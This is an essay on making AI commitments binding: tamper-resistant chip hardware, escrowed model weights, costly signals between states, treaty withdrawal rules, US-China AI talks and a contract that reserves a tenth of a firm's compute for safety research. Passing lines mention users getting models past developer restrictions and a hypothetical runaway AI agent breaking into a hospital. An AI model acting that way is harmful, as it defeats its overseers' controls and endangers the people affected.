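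FlexHEG's requirement for several signatures resembles dividing a key among several holders, but FlexHEG's signatories can reverse a change to the rules by approving another one. Key holders can't take back their consent. Once three of the five have opened the file, whoever receives the weights can copy them, and the other two holders can't prevent it.

Dividing a key also doesn't prevent a model from being used if an unencrypted copy exists, since anyone with that copy can run the model without the key. A developer very likely has such a copy, and even if it doesn't, it can't prove that, just as it can't prove deletion. If the company encrypts one file and hands out the key shares after training, it may still have another copy it can use.

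The protection therefore has to start before training. Petrie and colleagues describe devices that encrypt the weights whenever they leave the enclosure, so that only other approved devices can read them. The key holders could then decide which devices to approve. With such devices, a developer could also let another organisation run a model permanently and in private without giving it a readable copy.

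A divided key can also act as escrow for a promise to share a model. A developer could give researchers an encrypted copy and let any three of five institutions together unlock it if the service ends. Losing the key would undermine this promise, while a leaked copy would not, so the developer should choose the number of holders to guard against that loss.

### What the hardware cannot guarantee

Physical protection has limits. Petrie and Aarne think that a well-resourced state could probably compromise the best existing enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. A company is a weaker adversary, but it has the devices in its own building for years. Inspections help, because a breach of a large commitment would usually involve many chips. If inspectors examine one device in every thousand, chosen at random, and somebody has altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample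 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 3,000 altered devices, it rises to 95%. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise an altered device when they see one.

The rules also apply only to chips that have the hardware. In the example of North and South, either company could buy ordinary chips the day after making its commitment. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that binding rules in a few data centres add little to monitoring, since an owner willing to break its word openly can move the work elsewhere. A company would have to promise to buy only FlexHEG chips, and somebody would have to check its purchases. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development.

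The scheme also can't control weights that leave it unencrypted, which other people can train further on ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this further training would improve a model more than using about ten times as much computing would, and they suggest setting the limits cautiously. A designer who wants a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations might therefore let models leave unencrypted only if they were trained with fewer than 10²⁶.

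Another danger is locking in a faulty rule that nobody can change. The baseline rules are the clearest case, because they protect owners only if nobody can remove them, which means nobody can force a correction either. A ratchet that Aarne and Petrie describe has the same problem. It lets rules become looser over time but never stricter, so owners would not have to fear new demands. However, nobody could tighten a rule that failed to block something dangerous. A safety promise would need the reverse, with rules that could become stricter but never looser. A binding commitment limits the problem because it expires. The parties could also allow corrections during the term if, say, five of seven outside signatories agree.

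Whoever can sign updates would have a great deal of power. A company that can sign them alone can cancel its own promise, while an outsider with sole control can slow down or stop the company's business. Requiring many signatures reduces both dangers but makes it harder to repair a security flaw quickly. Petrie and Aarne would like to let signatories rule out certain future updates, such as new reporting demands. But writing that restriction into permanent code requires a precise definition of what it forbids, and a mistake in the definition would be permanent too.

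### What engineers have built

Several components already exist in other products. Apple includes a separate security processor in every iPhone, and Amazon uses its own network cards to isolate customers' work in its data centres. IBM and Private Machines sell small security processors whose enclosures have the highest American certification for physical protection. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of four such devices and no public report of anyone breaking them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the barrier.

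Nvidia's confidential computing feature encrypts data on its AI chips and can sign statements about the software they run. The early version worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were using such features to produce signed records of how a developer had trained a model. These records can support a claim about past use, but they can't stop the developer from running other software.

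Some prototypes exist. OpenMined, a non-profit, used confidential computing to test a model without the developer seeing the questions or the tester seeing the weights. Petrie and Aarne also mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power consumption, which roughly indicates what the chip is doing but doesn't count operations across a cluster.

In the 2025 reports, counting operations across many chips, checking them automatically and binding an owner for a fixed term existed only as designs. The estimates of overhead were also theoretical. For example, Petrie and Aarne calculated that encrypting the fast links between Nvidia's H100 chips would use about 3% of the chips' computing power, and encrypting all traffic to and from their memory would use about 11%. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still treated on-chip metering as a proposal. According to the paper,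 software could soon check a chip's approximate location by timing its replies, but a version built into tamper-resistant hardware needed more research.

The 2024 memo's goal was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the parts between 2 and 6 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness and set a target of at least 7 for all of them. A rating of 7 usually means a working prototype in realistic conditions. The 2025 plan was more cautious, proposing a project costing $10 million to $100 million, with deployment in two to four years if the parts proved easy to fit to existing machines.

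Until then, a company that wants to make a promise can use weaker tools. It can give auditors signed logs from confidential computing, put tamper-evident seals and cameras on its racks, and let inspectors compare the logs with the number of chips. These measures raise the chance that somebody notices a breach, but the penalty still has to come from a contract or a forfeitable stake.

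## How states can bind themselves

A university can sue a company for breaking a contract, but a state that breaks a promise to another state seldom faces a court it can't ignore. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for other ways to make a state's promises believable. They suppose that the United States may be the first country to build AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, and ask how it could convince rivals that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival. A rival that wasn't convinced might start a war to stop the United States from building it, even though nobody knows whether AI could give one country that much power.

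The promise doesn't have to be completely convincing. Suppose a war now would do a rival 10 units of harm and American domination later would do it 100. If war were sure to prevent domination, the rival would gain by fighting only if it thought domination was more than 10% likely. It might think there is a 50% chance that AI makes domination possible, a 60% chance that the United States gets there first and a 40% chance that it then abuses its power, or 12% overall. If the United States can lower the chance of abuse to 30%, the total falls to 9% and the rival no longer gains by fighting. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Patell and Guest think restraint is more workable when rivals are unsure what AI can do.

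### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest divide costly signals into four types, following the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Type | When the state pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would hurt its reputation if it reneged |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent on mobilising troops |
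| Installment cost | Later, often in stages | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps the promise | Assets that a third party holds and later returns |

Sunk and installment costs don't make a later attack less attractive, because the state pays them whether it attacks or not. They could still help if they showed a rival what kind of state it was dealing with. Patell and Guest use a simple model to explain why they don't show that either.

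In the model, state B can't tell whether state A is restrained or aggressive. A will later be able to dominate B, and doing so is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. If B goes to war before then, A loses c. Before B decides whether to fight, A can spend an amount m to show good intentions. A restrained A would spend up to c, the loss it avoids by preventing the war. An aggressive A would spend up to c + V, because it avoids the same loss and later gains V. If c is 10 and V is 50, these limits are 10 and 60. An aggressive A would therefore spend any amount that a restrained one would, so B learns nothing from the spending.

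Tying hands works differently because A incurs the penalty m only if it attacks. An aggressive A gets V − m from attacking and zero from holding back, so it holds back if m is at least V, which is 50 in this example. B still can't tell the two types apart, since both accept the penalty, but it no longer needs to because even an aggressive A holds back with a penalty that large. A penalty can reveal A's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive A is so afraid of B catching up that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. Even then, the penalty has to be at least c + V.

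Governments usually commit themselves by making a public pledge, but the penalty for breaking it may be small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments punish a broken promise mainly in their later dealings with the state that broke it, and a state that dominates the world may not need to deal with them.

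### When the state changes after it promises

The penalty also has to stay large as the state grows more powerful, a difficulty that Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A forfeit of $1 trillion would be about 3% of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's. If AI made that economy ten times as large, the same forfeit would be about 0.3% of it. In the earlier test, the gain from reversal (G) would rise while the loss (L) stayed the same. The chance of a penalty (p) would probably fall, because other countries would be less able to impose one.

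A state's intentions may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A rival can learn from a costly signal about the people who sent it, but other people may be in charge when powerful AI arrives. If a rival gives each American administration an 80% chance of being restrained, the chance that three in a row are restrained is only 51%. Even the same leaders may change their minds once domination is within reach. Regular talks help a little, because they give rivals newer evidence.

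Requiring more people to agree to an attack would make the outcome depend less on one leader. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening the role of Congress, although the history of American war powers shows how easily a president can get around a badly drafted rule. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without authorisation must report it within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days. Barack Obama's administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the limit did not apply. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat involving members of the armed forces if it lasted more than a week or the president expected it to. That requirement might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

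### Chips under another country's control

Reducible costs avoid some of the problems with reputation because the state has something concrete to lose. Patell and Guest propose that the United States put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its promise. They think chips are a promising choice. The United States could house many of them in a country it has little control over and still use them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

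It is hard to decide when the host should return most assets. If the host returned money on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait for the money and then attack. Chips avoid this problem because they can stay abroad indefinitely while their owner uses them. Alternatively, the host could keep the deposit until some years after the United States had reached an agreed level of AI development, giving rivals those years to catch up or negotiate.

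Making the deposit large enough is a harder problem. Two million chips at a hypothetical price of $30,000 each would make a deposit of $60 billion, which is huge for a company but small for a state deciding whether to dominate its rivals. Losing the computing power might hurt more than losing the money, particularly if those chips did a fifth of the country's AI work. But chips age, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones, and whoever was in power would have to approve each shipment. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or adding things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

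The United States might also take the chips back by force, using the same capabilities it had promised not to use. The host could partly guard against this by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival. The United States would then have to strike both countries at once, which is harder than striking one.

The host country also gains leverage over the owner, because it could threaten to seize the chips during a trade dispute. Spreading the chips over several countries would limit the damage. Chinese companies already know the risks of relying on distant hardware. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict their remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. After that move, the US may be reluctant to let another country do the same to American companies.

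Patell and Guest also consider automatic degradation, in which important assets lock or destroy themselves when sensors detect a forbidden attack. Their toy example is a switch that cuts the power to military data centres. Nobody has to decide to impose the penalty, but a rival could trigger it by faking the evidence.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. It gave Iran relief from sanctions in exchange for limits on its nuclear work. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This "snapback" meant that no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto, but a participant still had to start the process. Iran began openly exceeding the limits in July 2019, and the sanctions did not return until September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause. Russia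 and China refused to recognise the return of the sanctions.

### Guarantees that remove the option

A foreclosure guarantee makes an attack very difficult or impossible, so it should hold however powerful the state becomes and whoever leads it. Patell and Guest give two versions for AI, in which the United States could guarantee either that its systems lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapon, or that they would refuse to use those abilities even if the government told them to.

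Developers can't yet deliver either version. Users regularly get models to do things developers tried to prevent, and dangerous abilities tend to emerge as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to find and remove them. Hardware-enabled guarantees might one day help enforce such limits, but they are years away. Even a model that couldn't design weapons could contribute to ordinary research that somebody else used to build a weapon.

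Rivals would have to believe that the known systems were harmless and that there were no secret ones. Inspectors might have to track large amounts of compute across the United States to rule out secret systems. A harmless system could also help build a dangerous successor. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee, but they warn that this would make a badly chosen rule very hard to correct.

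States may find it easier to bind themselves with weapons that have built-in limits. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Either side might try to deceive the system that decides whether an attack has happened. A missile that disables itself when it enters a certain country's airspace would need a much simpler system, one that detects only the missile's location. But a rival would still have to check that the United States had not kept or built other missiles without the limit.

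### Physical steps in nuclear agreements

Governments have more experience giving up nuclear material and equipment than AI compute. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel, under a 20-year contract initially worth about $12 billion. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. The US government estimates that the uranium would have been enough for about 20,000 warheads. For much of the contract period, it fueled nearly a tenth of American electricity generation.

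Russia could have reversed the dilution if it had kept the uranium. Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, and reactor fuel is often around 4.4%. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, the standard formula gives about 193 separative work units, the measure of enrichment effort, to make a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium, but only about 61 from reactor fuel. Russia has large enrichment plants, so it could have re-enriched the diluted uranium with about a third of the original effort. But it shipped the uranium abroad, where power stations used it up, so it could not get it back.

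The sale removed a large amount of weapons material but left Russia with nuclear weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimates that Russia still has about 680 metric tons of highly enriched uranium. Russia was also paid well, which made the deal easier to accept and gave Russia a reason to continue it through two decades of changing relations with the United States.

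The Iran deal combined a physical step with promises that were easier to undo. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, according to the Obama administration. Iran agreed to remove the reactor's core vessel, fill the vessel's openings with concrete, and rebuild the reactor to a design that would make much less plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had removed the vessel and made it unusable. Iran also promised to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and to enrich it to no more than 3.67%.

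President Trump left the deal in May 2018, and Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The Arak reactor had still not started when Israel bombed it that month. The concrete in the reactor had helped keep it from starting even after the promises were broken, although problems with the redesign also contributed to the delay.

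Iran's disabling of its reactor core might not have lasted if Iran had been in more of a hurry to rebuild it. In January 2019 the head of its atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes like those it had promised to fill with concrete. The foreign negotiators had not known about the spares, which may or may not have been enough to rebuild the core. An inspector who watches a company disable its chips should therefore also ask what it has bought or ordered.

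### What these cases can't teach about software

The nuclear lessons apply best to chips and the machines that make them. Inspectors can count both and watch their owner destroy them, and replacing them takes time, which gives outsiders a chance to respond.

A state cannot bind itself by handing over or deleting model weights, because it can keep copies. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what enters and leaves a plant, but no similar check would reveal a hidden copy of a model.

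Retraining a deleted model also gets cheaper each year. Enriching uranium has become cheaper too, but it still requires ore or fuel and a plant that intelligence agencies have decades of practice finding. Better training methods, by contrast, can spread through research papers or employees who change jobs.

Nobody can take back computing time once it has been used, so it is closer to the reactor fuel. A state that wants its commitment to become harder to reverse over time can steadily provide computing time to foreign researchers and publish the results, much as Russia delivered fuel in yearly shipments.

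### How states leave treaties

The Iran deal was also easy to leave because the US government never treated it as a treaty. The State Department called it a set of political commitments in 2015, so Trump could withdraw without anyone's consent. Treaties usually set conditions for leaving. The table compares two nuclear treaties with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban artificial superintelligence. The draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

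| Treaty | Notice | Grounds for leaving | Must the state give its reasons? | What it must give up first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | "Extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests | Yes, to the other parties and the UN Security Council | Nothing |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | 6 months | The same | Yes, to the other party | Nothing |
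| Draft superintelligence treaty | 12 months | The same | The draft doesn't require it | Its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment |

The grounds for withdrawal sound strict, but in each case the state itself decides whether they apply. The notice period gives other states time to respond, but not always. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and said it needed to wait only one more day. The other members have never agreed on North Korea's legal status under the treaty, and the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty should require a state that suspends its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

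North Korea also kept the reactor, materials and skills it had built up as a member. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't make a departing state return anything. Similarly, a state could use its years inside an AI treaty to buy chips and train researchers, and then leave with both.

The INF Treaty shows how much destroying weapons can achieve after a treaty ends. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. The treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of having built a forbidden missile, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits. The old missiles were still gone, but both countries were free to build new ones.

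### Who may take a country out

A treaty's notice clause doesn't specify which part of a government may give notice of withdrawal. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, but the Constitution doesn't specify who may end one. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the power. Later presidents have left several treaties, including the INF Treaty, without a Senate vote. A president may therefore be able to withdraw alone from an agreement that required the approval of 67 senators.

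Congress tried to change this for NATO with a December 2023 law that forbids the president to withdraw without either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Like New York's rule for parks, the law requires two bodies to agree, and Congress could write a similar clause into any law that put an AI treaty into effect. But presidents may argue that such limits are unconstitutional, and no court has ruled on this law.

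Some courts have ruled that a government needs the legislature's approval to leave a treaty. In 2017 a South African court held that the government could not withdraw from the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government cancelled its notice. The UK Supreme Court ruled the same year that ministers needed an act of Parliament to start leaving the European Union. Parliament passed one within two months, so the requirement did not prevent withdrawal.

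China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress power over both ratifying and ending treaties. This is formally stricter than the American rule, but the Communist Party controls both the committee and the government, so requiring the committee's consent to end a treaty adds little protection.

### The draft superintelligence treaties

The draft on the book's website would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. States would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored sites. They would create an international agency to inspect those sites and set technical limits.

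A state could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to send its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment to places the agency approved, or make them permanently unusable. A state that followed this rule would gain almost nothing by leaving. But a government planning to build superintelligence has no reason to give up its chips first. The draft therefore lets the remaining members use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against a state that has left if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. A small country might believe that threat, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and might reasonably doubt that anyone would carry it out against them.

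The draft also makes it easier to loosen its main limit, the training threshold, than to leave the treaty. A single state can block an amendment to the treaty's text, but the agency's 15-member council can change the threshold by a simple majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise it. The threshold may need to change quickly as methods improve, but that is mainly a reason to make it easy to lower. The drafters could require a larger majority to raise the threshold than to lower it.

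MIRI's technical governance team focuses more on the United States and China in a related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so it wants the two countries to lead a coalition and form its first council. The training ceiling is again 10²⁴ operations, and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring.

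Inspections of suspected secret sites would need the council's consensus. On a council with only two members, either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Both would probably refuse to join without that veto. To compensate, Scher and colleagues let each country run its own intelligence effort, with access to everything the coalition's technical body learns. China could then discover a breach that it had no power to inspect, and would have to decide whether to respond with sanctions, force or withdrawal. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

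### Talks between the United States and China

Actual talks between the two governments are far less ambitious. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led a first exchange on AI in September 2026. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

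Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be able to start major military operations on its own. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's official account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The agreement on military decisions is a public pledge, which binds the two states only weakly. It would also be very hard to check, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it.

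Reporting rules could make the incident channel a more testable commitment. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel could not rest on a verbal agreement. It called for rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to comply.

Before either government could notify the other of an incident, it would need to hear about it from its own companies, as the China analyst Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. California's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents would be far too slow if a runaway AI agent had broken into a Chinese hospital and Beijing suspected an attack. The two governments could agree to notify each other within, say, 24 hours of learning about such a break-in. This would be a modest duty, but the victim would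 often know if the other side had failed to give notice.

By late November 2026 the US and Chinese governments had scheduled another round of AI talks for the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government had publicly offered to limit training, place chips abroad or accept inspections.

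## A worked design for reserving a tenth of a company's compute

A company can make a lasting promise about its own chips without waiting for governments to agree. Suppose Alder, an invented AI developer, has 500,000 Nvidia H200 chips and wants to reserve 10% of its compute for safety research for ten years. The figures for Alder are illustrative, but the penalty for breaking its promise is based on real chip rents from late 2026.

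### Choosing the terms

Alder promises a tenth of the chip-hours of every model of chip it has, so nobody needs to work out how many chips of one model equal one of another. If it promised a tenth of its chips overall, it could hand over the oldest ones. A promise of a tenth of its operations would let it buy H100s for the researchers and keep the H200s, because both chips do the same number of operations per second, even though the H200 has more and faster memory. Alder also promises a minimum equal to the operations of 50,000 H200s, in case its fleet shrinks.

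The total has to include leased chips. Otherwise, Alder could lease all its new chips and the reserve would never grow. Anthropic, for example, leases about 325,000 chips from SpaceX, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Alder must also reserve a tenth of the hours the chips could have run, so it can't shrink the reserve by leaving chips idle.

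The reserved chips must be able to work together. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are rising for large training clusters and falling for those with fewer than about 5,000 chips (IT之家, *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). Musk has an interest in saying this because SpaceX rents out large clusters, but if he is right, ten separate groups of 5,000 chips are worth less than one group of 50,000. Alder therefore promises that at least 30,000 of the reserved chips will form a single cluster.

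An outside panel decides what counts as safety research. A project qualifies if its main aim is to find, measure or prevent harmful behaviour in AI systems, and if the researchers will publish their results, except for details the panel considers dangerous. Testing that Alder would have to do anyway before selling a product does not qualify. Some cases will be hard to judge, such as a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, which may also help Alder fix a product. The panel should probably accept such work if outsiders can use the results too. At least half the hours go to researchers outside the company.

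An independent charitable trust holds the right to the reserved hours, and scientific academies appoint its seven trustees. Five universities have ten-year contracts for some of the hours, so a university could still sue if the trustees were too lenient. To reduce or end the reservation, Alder's board must vote for the change twice, a year apart, and five of the trustees must agree. In the earlier survival calculation, adding an independent second body raised the chance of lasting ten years from 3% to 54%.

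Meters record the number of chips of each model, the hours each was available, who signed each job and how long jobs waited. Waiting times matter because Alder could supply every hour it owes but make the system so slow that few people use it. The trust chooses the auditor, and Alder pays the fees three years in advance. The auditor compares the logs with electricity bills and purchase records and visits data centres without warning.

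The reserve provides 438 million chip-hours a year, and researchers may not need them all. Unlike oil, computing can't be stored, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, so the trust may rent out spare hours and spend the money on researchers' salaries. Alder never gets the spare hours back, so it has one less reason to discourage researchers from using them.

If Alder falls short, it has 90 days to make up the missing hours. After that, the trust takes money from a deposit Alder paid at the start. If Alder keeps defaulting, the trust can claim the chips.

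### The key clause

In plain words, the central clause might read:

> Every quarter for ten years, Alder will make available to the Trust at least a tenth of the chip-hours of each model of chip that it owns, leases or controls through another company. The total will never be less than the computing power of 50,000 H200 chips, and at least 30,000 of the chips will form one connected cluster. Only the Trust's researchers and tenants may use these hours. For every hour that Alder fails to provide and does not make up within 90 days, the Trust will keep one and a half times the current market rent from Alder's deposit. If Alder provides less than half of what it owes for two quarters in a row, it will hand over the chips listed in the annex. Alder will not transfer its chips, its models or most of its research staff to anyone who has not accepted this promise in writing. Nobody may weaken this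 clause unless Alder's board votes to do so twice, a year apart, and five of the seven trustees agree, with no answer from the trustees counting as a refusal.

The full contract would define "available" and "market rent". Alder would also need its lenders' written consent to hand over chips, and the trust would need an agreement with a data-centre company that could house them.

### How large the deposit must be

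By the earlier test, the chance of a penalty times its size must exceed what Alder would gain by breaking the promise. That gain is at least the rent it could charge for the reserved chips, which is $876 million for 438 million chip-hours at $2 each. If the chance that Alder is caught and penalized is 50%, the penalty must be more than about $1.75 billion for each year of full default.

That rent is out of date. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports an offer of almost exactly the right size. SpaceX was seeking a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s at around $5 per GPU per hour. At that price, a year's use is worth $2.19 billion and the deposit must exceed $4.38 billion.

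The result depends heavily on which price is used. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price 29% higher than an index of actual deals in the same month. Anthropic's lease from SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, works out to about $5.27 per chip-hour, including storage and networking.

| Rent per chip-hour | What the price refers to | A year's use of 50,000 chips | Deposit must exceed (50% chance of penalty) |
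|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Round figure | $0.88 billion | $1.75 billion |
| $2.74 | H100 deals, from EconoTimes | $1.20 billion | $2.40 billion |
| $3.53 | H100 advertisements, from EconoTimes | $1.55 billion | $3.09 billion |
| $5.00 | SpaceX's H200 offer, from Sen | $2.19 billion | $4.38 billion |
| $5.27 | Anthropic's lease, calculated from Tesla Mag | $2.31 billion | $4.62 billion |
| $6.53 | H200 deals, from Sen | $2.86 billion | $5.72 billion |

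The contract has to name a price source, and Alder would prefer one that reports low prices. S&P Global Energy publishes daily prices for four Nvidia chips, but they cover on-demand and interruptible rentals. IT Business Net's *Compute Desk and Perpetuals Technology Partner to Launch the First Compute Futures* (2026) reports that Compute Desk, a financial data company, builds its indexes from private deals for bulk, reserved capacity. Those deals are closer to a ten-year reservation but harder for outsiders to check. Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026) reports that the US futures regulator was examining whether compute prices are reliable and whether traders could manipulate them. Alder itself could push an index down by renting some chips cheaply to a friendly company. Using the middle value of three indexes, averaged over a quarter, would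 make this manipulation more expensive.

A deposit fixed in dollars could soon be too small. H200 rents rose 160% during 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A deposit equal to 18 months' rent in January would have covered less than seven months' rent after that rise. Forecasts can't solve this, because the longest price forecasts 杨 mentions cover 36 months and Alder's promise lasts ten years. The trust should recalculate the deposit every quarter and require Alder to top it up when rents rise or the fleet grows.

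With better detection, a smaller deposit is enough. If the meters and auditor catch a default 90% of the time, and the trust keeps the money in 80% of those cases, the chance of a penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. At $5 an hour, the deposit must exceed $3.04 billion instead of $4.38 billion.

It also makes a court less likely to treat the forfeit as a penalty. If Alder had only a 50% chance of having to pay, the forfeit would have to exceed $10 for each missing hour to deter a default, while a university could rent a replacement for about $6.53. With a 72% chance, just under $7 is enough. The clause sets the forfeit at one and a half times the rent, or $7.50 at present, which is enough as long as the chance is above two-thirds. The deposit for a full year's default is then about $3.29 billion. If Alder pays 10% a year for its capital and the deposit earns 4%, the deposit costs Alder about $197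 million a year and makes the reservation 9% more expensive.

This deposit would not stop Alder from abandoning the promise for good. Over ten years the chips would be worth $21.9 billion in rent, even if neither rents nor the fleet grew. Alder's expected loss from the deposit is 0.72 × $3.29 billion, or $2.37 billion, which is about 13 months' rent. The trust has that long to take possession of the chips before breaking the promise becomes profitable. The clause lets it claim them after six months, which leaves seven for a court case. If the case took longer, the deposit would be too small.

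The trust should also hold the whole deposit until the end. If it returned a tenth each year as a reward for compliance, the first repayment would reduce the deposit to $2.96 billion, below the $3.04 billion needed.

### Testing the six routes of reversal

| Route | Obstacle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Open repeal | Two board votes and the consent of five trustees | Trustees may come to share the board's view |
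| Quiet redefinition | An outside panel approves projects | Some approved research may mainly help Alder's products |
| Non-performance | Meters and a forfeit for each missing hour | Slow networks and poor technical support |
| Substitution of an unbound asset | The tenth covers owned and leased chips of every model | A partner may run Alder's models on its own chips |
| Change of owner or structure | A new owner must accept the promise | Staff may leave one by one, or Alder may go bankrupt |
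| Override by a court or government | Alder owes the lost time later | The government can keep the chips as long as it likes |

Alder would most likely use substitution. It could let a large cloud company run and sell its models on chips that Alder neither owns nor leases, in exchange for a share of the revenue. Alder's business would then grow without its own fleet growing. The contract could count every chip that runs an Alder model, but then the cloud company, which has made no commitment, would have to accept meters in its data centres.

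No contract can stop a government from requisitioning the chips. It would be unfair for Alder to forfeit its deposit because of an order it had resisted, so the trust suspends the forfeits and adds the lost time to the end of the term. But Alder might welcome such an order, or even ask a friendly ministry for one, so the contract should suspend the forfeits only if Alder challenges the order in court and passes on to the trust any payment it receives for the chips.

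Poor service on the reserved cluster is a smaller loophole, but managers could exploit it without anyone's approval. The universities could run a standard job on both the reserved cluster and Alder's own chips and compare the speeds. If the job runs 20% slower on the reserved cluster, each hour there would count as 0.8 of an hour toward the commitment.

### When the promise is a mistake

Ten years is long for a commitment in this market. In SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Rent forecasts have also been badly wrong. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that before late 2025 most observers expected H100 and H200 rents to drop considerably as newer chips arrived. Instead, customers booked new capacity months before it came online. If Alder had promised its chips in 2025 because it expected them to become cheap, it would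 have given up far more than it intended.

Rents can also change with government policy. The hourly rent for Nvidia's newer B300 chip rose from $4.55 to $7.72 in about a year, then fell 7% within weeks when the United States restricted Chinese companies' access, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

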